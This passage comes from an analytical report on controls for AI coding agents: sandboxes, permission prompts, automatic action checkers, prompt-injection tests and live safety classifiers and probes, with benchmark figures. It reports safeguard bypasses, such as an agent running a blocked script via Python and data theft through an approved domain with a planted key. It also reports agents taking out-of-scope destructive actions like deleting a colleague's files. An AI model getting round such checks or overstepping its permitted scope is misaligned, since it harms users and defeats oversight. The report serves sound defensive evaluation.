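Boundary-Bench contains no attacks, so it measures the drawbacks of restrictions but not their benefit. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures both. It plants malicious instructions in the files, tools and services used in 23 coding tasks, and switches the harnesses' own controls on and off one at a time. All six harnesses ran the same model, GLM-5.2, with ten runs per task and setting. Task success is the share of checks on the legitimate work that passed, and attack success is the share of checks that found a harmful effect. Each control was tested on its own tasks, so the rows of the table can't be used to rank the controls.

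| Control | Harnesses compared | Task success, off → on | Attack success, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 6 | 91% → 66% | 57% → 0.8% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 70% → 36% | 8% → 0.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 6 | 99% → 98% | 98% → 50% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 95% → 99.8% | 42% → 1.3% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 82% → 82% | 95% → 47% |
| Limits on external tools | 6 | 73% → 74% | 82% → 54% |
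| Filter for injected instructions | 1 | 85% → 83% | 27% → 23% |

Of the 162 checks lost under network isolation, 161 were for work that needed the network. In one task, the agent had to install a package from an online registry, and the installation also triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. Network isolation stopped both. It also raised total input tokens by 42%, although two of the six harnesses used fewer.

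Forbidding dangerous commands increased task success because some attacks had spoiled the legitimate work, for example by copying a secret key into a report.

Controls of the same kind varied greatly in effectiveness between harnesses. Codex's limits on file locations stopped every attack, while Claude Code's stopped none. Qwen Code blocked a malicious script from running directly, but the agent then ran it through the Python interpreter, which was on the list of allowed commands. Operators therefore need to test a control in the harness they will use. These results come from one model and a small set of tasks, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

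Allowing access only to approved domains blocks less legitimate work than cutting off the network. In Boundary-Bench, network limits alone made only one task impossible. But data can still leave through an approved domain. Anthropic reports an attack on Cowork, its agent for office work, in which a planted file contained the attacker's key for Anthropic's service. The agent used that key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, and the network filter allowed it because Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's service. Boundary-Bench's list may allow similar theft, because it includes GitHub and the cloud storage services of Amazon and Google, where an attacker could also have an account.

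Inspecting the content of approved requests can close part of this gap. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the Cowork session's own access token. Singh and Srinivasa tested a filter that searched outgoing requests for complete lines from a file of secrets. It blocked no legitimate uploads but missed two attacks that sent a secret without the rest of its line.

### Fewer permission prompts

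A sandbox can also save time, because an agent that can do little damage needs less supervision. Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands. *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced these prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. At the earlier estimate of about 50 cents per approval, that saves $42 for every 100 prompts that would have appeared without a sandbox. These savings might therefore cover the cost of a sandbox even if it prevents no harm, provided it doesn't cause many tasks to fail. Anthropic doesn't report the sample size or the number of failed tasks.

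Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both companies were describing their own products, and they may have counted interruptions differently.

Removing approvals without restricting the agent is much riskier. When Zhu and colleagues let harnesses skip approval instead of having a second model review requests, task success rose from 77% to 95%, but attack success rose from 29% to 96%.

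### Setting up and maintaining a sandbox

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the effort of setting up Claude Code's built-in sandbox as minimal on a Mac and low on Linux. It rates the effort as medium for a ready-made development container and high for a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Containers and virtual machines also take time to start. Native sandboxes avoid most of this delay. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, notes that Codex isolates commands without the overhead of a container.

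Claude Code's built-in sandbox is the easiest option, but it protects less than the others. It covers shell commands, but not the agent's own file tools or any external tool servers on the same machine. By default, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer, including files that contain credentials. The sandbox is also off until someone enables it, which is common for security mechanisms in coding harnesses. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten kinds of mechanism in 40 harnesses and confirmed 205 implementations, of which 109 were off by default.

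Maintaining a sandbox may take more work than setting it up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Anthropic's documentation lists tools that don't work inside the sandbox, including Docker, most database clients and, on a Mac, Git connections over SSH. An operator can exempt particular commands, but these run with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default, so an organisation that depends on the sandbox has to change that setting.

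Stronger isolation brings other problems. Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent outside and kept only code execution inside. The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from customers' security monitoring software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but they can't watch it live.

A proxy could let the coding agent deploy software to production without holding the credentials. The cloud version of Claude Code uses a similar proxy for Git. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and holds the user's Git credentials. It checks each request, for example to confirm that the agent is changing only the permitted branch, and then adds the credentials itself. An attacker who fooled the agent could still misuse any request that the proxy allows.

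## Human approval compared with automatic approval

A sandbox reduces permission prompts, but some tasks need actions that it forbids, such as deploying software or deleting a branch on a shared server. Coding agents used to ask the user to approve or reject these actions. Since spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have offered a second model that decides instead, and Anthropic now makes this the default in Claude Code. Whether this is better than human approval depends on how carefully people actually review actions and which dangerous actions the model can detect.

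### Why people stop reading prompts

Each permission prompt stops the agent and interrupts the user. After many harmless requests, people start to approve without reading, a habit that security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

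The approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex approves 99.1% of requests, even though it checks each one. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they have spotted a danger. Users' attempts to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

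Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Developers who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents were more likely to do so than those who hadn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each person used agents.

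Reading the approval prompt isn't always enough either. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval of everything. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

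Some tools try to learn from a user's past approvals. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that learns from those approvals could then permit actions that nobody ever considered.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is Claude Code's automatic alternative to permission prompts. It handles each proposed action in up to five steps:

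1. Claude Code applies any fixed rules that the user or organisation has written. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let dangerous commands skip the later steps.
2. It allows reading and most edits to files in the project folder without a check. Users can review these edits through version control, and skipping the check saves time. Edits to some sensitive files, such as Git settings, still need one.
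3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a checking model. In this fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the fast stage flags an action, the model considers it again with step-by-step reasoning. The verdict of this reasoning stage decides whether the action runs.
5. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

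In both stages of this cascade, the checking model reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't lead the checker to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

Removing tool results can hide information the checker needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the checker can't determine whose job it is or whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

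OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, examines only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside. Manual approval would interrupt the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approves 713 of them and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user about the other three. At the earlier estimate of about 50 cents per approval, manual approval would cost $360 and Auto-review $1.50, excluding the cost of running Auto-review itself.

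### What the reasoning stage gives up

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 generated attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Stages used | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
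| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the fast stage flags. It also clears about 11% of the dangerous ones, which raises the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. That increase is only about five of the 52 cases, so its size is uncertain, but the synthetic attacks show the same pattern.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the checker's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

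At the combined error rates of both stages in the earlier example, the reasoning stage saves about 8 cents per checked action if a false block costs $1. It also misses more harmful actions. If 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, the saving outweighs the extra misses as long as the average harmful action costs less than about $78,000. But in auto mode a false block often leads only to a retry. If a retry costs 5 cents, the limit falls to about $3,900, before counting the cost of the reasoning itself.

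An organisation building its own checker for an agent with production access might therefore prefer to block everything the fast stage flags. It would also have to change the fallback rule, because the fast stage alone would wrongly block 8.5% of harmless actions. An agent would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions, compared with 5,000 when both stages run.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

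To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode.

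The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

Even early in a session, testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Fatigue made their review worse, but showing them fewer prompts would not have made it good.

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, raising the total from 937 to 943. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

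The result also changes the break-even loss for human approval. In the earlier example, requiring approval for every action broke even at about $60,000 per harmful action, assuming that reviewers caught 83% of them and took 30 seconds per approval. If they catch 13.6%, the figure rises to about $360,000. If they also click reflexively, taking three seconds instead of 30, it falls to about $36,000, but the agent still has to wait for the user to return and click.

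Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did better. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad approval. Developers protecting their own systems might catch considerably more than 13.6%. Each tester saw only one planted command, and it was "clearly dangerous", the easiest kind for a checker to recognise. Anthropic doesn't say how often auto mode blocked the harmless commands in these sessions.

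Other evidence also suggests that human approval is a weak control, though how weak is uncertain. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either human approval of each action or review by a model.

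Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manually approved sessions may have offered more opportunities for serious harm.

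### Requests that leave the limits unstated

An independent test of auto mode had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests to cancel jobs, restart services, clean up stored files or delete branches. Each request makes the user's aim clear but leaves the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear. An answer key defines what the agent may change. The researchers recorded 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of those outside the permitted scope went ahead.

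This is partly because the checker doesn't examine edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the agents' changes. The problem was worst in tasks to clean up stored files, where 93% of out-of-scope actions went ahead. When the expected command-line tool was missing, agents often edited the files that recorded the system's state instead. Anthropic still exempts most project edits from the check. The exemption is likely to be most dangerous when a project file controls a live system, as a deployment configuration can.

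However, the exemption accounts for only about 11 of the 81 percentage points. The checker missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions among the 160 actions it examined. It also blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it was no more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one. A checker that lacked the information to tell them apart would behave the same way.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in November by running AmPermBench on newer versions of three coding agents. The checkers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. Of the 143 such actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of ticket numbers. The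 answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had stated this rule, and the checker let the agent delete a colleague's files.

The researchers then added one statement of scope to each request, such as that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to a particular component. They gave the checkers the same recorded actions again and had the agents repeat the tasks from the start.

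| Product | Out-of-scope actions missed | Permitted actions blocked | Tasks with the correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% | 25% → 94% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% | 34% → 99% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% | 21% → 49% |

Claude Code's figures are imprecise because its agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, and repeated checks of those actions missed between 10 and 16 of them. But all three checkers made fewer errors of both kinds, which changing a filter's threshold can't achieve. Without the statements, 13 of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with changes outside the permitted scope. When the tasks were repeated with the statements, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions.

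Paying for a stronger checking model from the same company was much less effective. It did not reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from a separate test, the change raised false blocks from 23 to 134.

Tool results helped checkers only when they also had a statement of scope. In a common test procedure with several models, checkers without a statement missed 58% of out-of-scope actions, and 62% when they could also read tool results. With a statement, they missed 9%, and tool results reduced this to 2%. For jobs identified only by a number, the miss rate fell from 60% to 4%. Anthropic's decision to hide tool results therefore makes some honest mistakes harder to catch, although it also makes planted instructions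 less dangerous.

Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the answer key, so every statement was complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits. But writing one sentence before a task takes far less time than answering dozens of prompts during it, and an organisation can put permanent limits in the project's instructions.

### Why the results differ

Each test of Claude Code's checker measures its ability to recognise something different. The table also includes attacks from the AI safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic used these attacks to improve the checker.

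| Test | What makes the action wrong | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | It sends data to an outsider | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements (Anthropic) | It carries out a deliberate attack | 7% |
| Planted commands (Anthropic) | The command is clearly dangerous | 11% |
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | It goes beyond what the user agreed to | 17% |
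| AmPermBench, April (Ji and colleagues) | It breaks a limit that is usually unstated | 81% |
| AmPermBench, November (Yang and colleagues) | It breaks a limit that is usually unstated | 54% |
| The same actions with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | It breaks a stated limit | 8% |

The tests used different versions of the checker, so small differences between rows mean little. The large gap exists because only some harmful commands are recognizable from the command itself. Uploading a password file to a stranger is wrong in almost any context, but deleting a colleague's files looks exactly like deleting the user's own. The checker can therefore have a low miss rate on dangerous commands and a very high one on ambiguous requests.

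AmPermBench doesn't show that human approval would be better, because nobody has reported a comparison with people on these tasks. Users who read each prompt would have an advantage, because they know which files and jobs are theirs. But the prompt might show only a job number, and the tester experiment suggests that many users would approve the request anyway.

How often each kind of mistake occurs depends on the task. The agents in Yang and colleagues' study almost never proposed anything out of scope when the task named its targets, but did so in 34–63% of cases when the request gave only a range of tickets. An operator whose staff make vague requests about shared systems can expect results closer to AmPermBench than to Anthropic's experiment.

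### Planted instructions

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each, with goals such as stealing data or committing fraud. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

This result shows more about the models than about auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks switched off. That left the checker almost nothing to prevent. A checker helped more clearly in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review reduced attack success from 19% to 5.8%.

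Trajectory Labs also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attackers who adapt to the current system may do better, as adaptive attackers did against most defences on AgentDojo. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley describes a later report of a successful attack outside the 72 scenarios. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic approval is better than constant prompts but wants more independent tests of the injection result. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

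### Which actions still need a person

Claude Code has several permission modes, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* suggests a use for each. The main ones are:

| Mode | What runs without asking | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | Sensitive work or unfamiliar code |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands | Code that the user is reviewing |
| Auto | Everything that passes the check | Long tasks |
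| Don't ask | Only actions approved in advance; it refuses the rest | Automated pipelines and scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Isolated containers and virtual machines |

Organisations can mix automatic and human approval within a session. Fixed rules can require human approval for particular commands, even in auto mode, or forbid commands altogether. The checker also applies limits that a user states in the conversation, such as a request not to push code, but Anthropic warns that these limits can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic keeps manual approval as the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

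Requiring human approval helps only if someone reads the prompts. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect the exact code changes an agent makes were less likely to approve four risky types of action without close review, including changes to production settings and destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that showing reviewers the effect of an action as well as the command may help.

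Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. An operator of the coding agent with production credentials could follow this advice by requiring a person to approve every deployment, database change and deletion, and leaving routine commands to the automatic check.

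## Measurements from filters in live services

Most of the filter tests so far used requests that researchers chose. A company that runs a filter in a live service can also measure how often it blocks real users' requests and how it performs when many requests arrive at once. Two of the most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, whose filter looks for information on dangerous weapons, and Uber, whose filter keeps customer-facing agents to their intended job.

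### What live traffic adds

As in the earlier benchmarks, a filter's false block rate depends heavily on the mix of requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for hacking requests on several collections of harmless sessions, using the same thresholds for each. The filter flagged 0.6% of ordinary coding sessions, 2.5% of synthetic sessions and 6.9% of sessions from deployment data.

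In a shadow deployment, a filter scores live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. The operator learns how often the filter would have intervened without exposing users to its mistakes. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a rule meant to detect fabricated text by how repetitive it is. On its first day in shadow mode, the rule wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The error would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it before the rule could affect anyone. The rule then flagged nothing for 26 days, which is good evidence about false alarms but little evidence about whether it would catch a real fabrication.

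Live requests have no labels, so a shadow deployment shows what a filter flags but not which flags are correct. Similarly, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) note in *Persona Guardrail* that when a new filter disagrees with the current one, the disagreement identifies a case to review but doesn't show which filter is wrong. Misses are even harder to find. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the filter misses 2% of those, a reviewer would need to read 50,000 requests on average to find one miss.

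Operators discover some of a filter's misses only after months of use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports on a filter that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. From April to June, 15 kinds of threat required additions to the filter. Sangfor's staff had previously managed at most three or four additions a month, so the company automated most of the work. The cost of a filter should include this upkeep, which a one-off benchmark can't measure.

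### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons. A written "constitution" lists permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as the purification of restricted chemicals. Anthropic trains the filters on examples that language models generate from this constitution.

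*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with one filter for prompts and another for replies. The reply filter scored text token by token, so the service could show a reply immediately and stop it partway through. Both filters were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and guarded the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In automated tests, the filters raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to 95%.

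The researchers used the cost per token on a sample of real queries to estimate that the system needs 23.7% more computing. They also ran it on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, where refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The rules and thresholds mattered far more than this uncertainty. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had tuned for maximum security, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. The improved method refused 1.74% when its rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate when they covered chemical weapons alone. If every refusal were a mistake that cost $5, as in the earlier chatbot example, the three versions would cost $2.20, 8.7 cents and 1.9 cents per conversation.

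The software around a filter can also fail. During Anthropic's public test of the prototype, a fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply.

### Three changes in the second version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three changes that made the system cheaper and harder to defeat.

The first change was an "exchange classifier", which judged each reply together with its prompt because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. It checked the prompt, then kept checking the conversation as the reply grew. It used 50% more compute than the older pair of filters because a larger model now read the replies.

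The second change was a cascade, in which a first-stage filter read all traffic and passed roughly 10% to a second stage that cost about three times as much per exchange. If the second stage costs 1 per exchange, the cascade formula gives an average cost of 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, which matches the researchers' own figure. Passing on half as much traffic would have saved only about 12%, so any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage. The new system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounted for a factor of three, and the cascade for a factor of about two.

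The third change replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which it needs anyway to write its reply. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function σ converts the total to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

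Anthropic had tested the idea a year earlier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe detected dangerous prompts about as well as a separate filter 2% of the size of the guarded model. Retraining only the guarded model's last layer worked slightly better than a separate filter a quarter of the model's size. The costs in that study were illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models secret. Nobody had yet tried to defeat the probes directly, whereas the 2026 system went through an estimated 1,736 hours of such attempts.

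In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier. The verdict on those exchanges weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives an average compute of about 0.055, an eighth of the previous 0.43. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report the same eightfold reduction.

Combining the two scores also improved detection. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. This supports the earlier argument that similar filters tend to fail on the same inputs, and suggests that a second filter should work differently from the first.

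### Comparing the four systems

The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the first. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Model guarded | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
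| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The large drop in compute follows from the design. The vulnerability rates are less certain because the last three are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities.

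*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures are not comparable. The 0.38% is an increase in refused conversations, each of which can contain several queries, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. The older and newer systems also used different rules and thresholds. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues rebuilt the older design with stricter limits on false blocks, its refusal rate was 0.073%. The newer system's rate is about a third lower than that.

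The final system refused more traffic than the two before it, but some or all of the difference may be because people ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 different questions than they ask Claude Opus 4. The final figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, whereas the comparison describes its refusal rates as coming from the first week after deployment. All four figures count correct refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic blocked by mistake.

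If the difference is real, the final system costs less to run than the cascade but wrongly blocks more requests. Assuming the first system added 23.7% to the cost of a reply, as the 2025 version did, switching from the cascade to the final system saves about 5.8% of the cost of a reply and wrongly blocks another 14 requests in 100,000. If a reply costs 1 cent and both systems stop the same attacks, the switch saves money overall only if a false block costs less than about $4.

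Anthropic's figure of about 1% extra computing assumes that the filter guards Claude Opus 4. The second-stage classifier uses the same amount of computing per token whatever model it guards, so its share of the total would be higher for a model that needs less computing.

Refusal rates on public conversation logs predicted live rates fairly well. Anthropic set the first two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. On live traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, both within a factor of three of the WildChat rate. An operator without its own traffic could use public logs to make a similar estimate before launch.

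### Probes at other companies

Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini service to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which are common in real use. Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, while other designs raised too many false alarms. Taking the highest score in the prompt, or in any short stretch of it, worked better. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but at more than ten times the training cost.

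Their cascade differs from Anthropic's in that the probe can block a request by itself. The probe allows prompts with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash did when judging every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe is almost free to run, this implies that only about 2% of prompts went to the language model. However, the new probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

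A probe that does negligible arithmetic can still slow a service down. Alfano and colleagues measured this in a service that ran a model on four graphics processors (GPUs) and held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared one of the GPUs reduced output by 4.8% and raised the median delay before the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Much of this delay comes from scheduling the checks and waiting for scores.

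Running the probe on a fifth GPU cut the loss of output to 0.6%. But the service then used 25% more hardware, so its output per GPU was about 20% lower than without a probe. Sharing a GPU is therefore cheaper, and a separate one is worthwhile only if an operator needs to avoid the extra delay.

### Fitting a filter into 100 milliseconds

Anthropic's reports give figures for computing but not for delay. Persona Guardrail, the filter that Pal and colleagues built at Uber, had to meet a strict latency limit. It compares each message with a list of the agent's intended tasks and blocks attacks and unrelated requests, such as a medical question to a ride-booking assistant. One check runs before the agent starts and another before the user sees the reply, so the user waits for both.

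Uber limits each check to a small, fixed fraction of the time the application already takes, so that users don't notice the added delay. For Uber's agents, this means 90% of checks must finish in under 100 milliseconds. Pal and colleagues don't state the fraction, but if it were 5%, for example, a check on an agent that takes two seconds could take up to 100 milliseconds.

One processor was tested at 5 to 50 requests per second. The median check took 19–25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57–61 milliseconds, both well within the latency budget. The 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds as the load increased, passing 100 at 30 requests per second. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. Two checks would add roughly 40–50 milliseconds to a typical exchange.

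The filter is a general-purpose language model, a kind that took 0.4 seconds or more per check in the earlier benchmarks. Two features of the task make it much faster here:

- **One-token answers:** the model replies only "allow" or "block". This avoids most of the slow work of writing output, so almost all the delay comes from reading the prompt.
- **A shared prompt prefix:** every prompt starts with the same instructions and policy, which make up about 93% of the input. The server processes them once and stores the result. If a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model typically has to read only about 70 new ones.

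Uber also rejects prompts longer than 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the model. Pal and colleagues don't explain what happens to those requests. If users get a refusal, the limit may block more legitimate requests than the model does. If the requests go through unchecked, attackers can get around the filter by sending longer prompts.

The choice of model involved a compromise between delay, false blocks and misses.

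| Model | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks let through | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33–51% | 11% | 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16–23% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 7–15% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1–4% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 0–1% | 15% | 95 ms |

The chosen model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, which makes it faster than some much smaller models. It blocked the fewest harmless requests but let through the most attacks. That trade-off may suit a ride-booking assistant, where a bad answer usually does little damage, but not an agent that can move money. Its median delay was 95 milliseconds in this comparison and about 20 milliseconds in the load test, probably because the serving set-ups differed.

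Uber reports that its filter has a false block rate below 1% and a miss rate below 2% in production. On Pal and colleagues' own benchmark, the best version had rates of 3.6% and 4.7%. To estimate the production rates, Uber has a stronger model label a sample of traffic without access to the filter's verdicts. People then review the cases where the model and the filter disagree, and some where they agree. The researchers don't give the sample size, and the miss rate estimate is less reliable than the false block estimate because violations are harder to find.

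### Who can use each technique

A probe needs the guarded model's activations, which providers don't give to API customers. It also works only with the model it was trained on, so an operator who changes models has to train a new probe.

| Technique | Model developer | Organisation hosting an open model | API customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes, on its own traffic |
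| Judging replies together with prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cascade of separate filters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear probe or retrained last layer | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-token filter with a stored prefix | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with network delay if the filter is remote |

Organisations that host open models can now use existing software for some of the work of running probes. Alfano and colleagues provide instructions for adding their probes to vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve language models. *Undercurrent* (2026) is an open-source library that runs probes on live traffic and can stop a reply partway through, though users must supply a trained probe. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a probe that detects personal information for the Japanese company's AI agents. The probe performed about as well as a language model acting as judge and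 cost far less.

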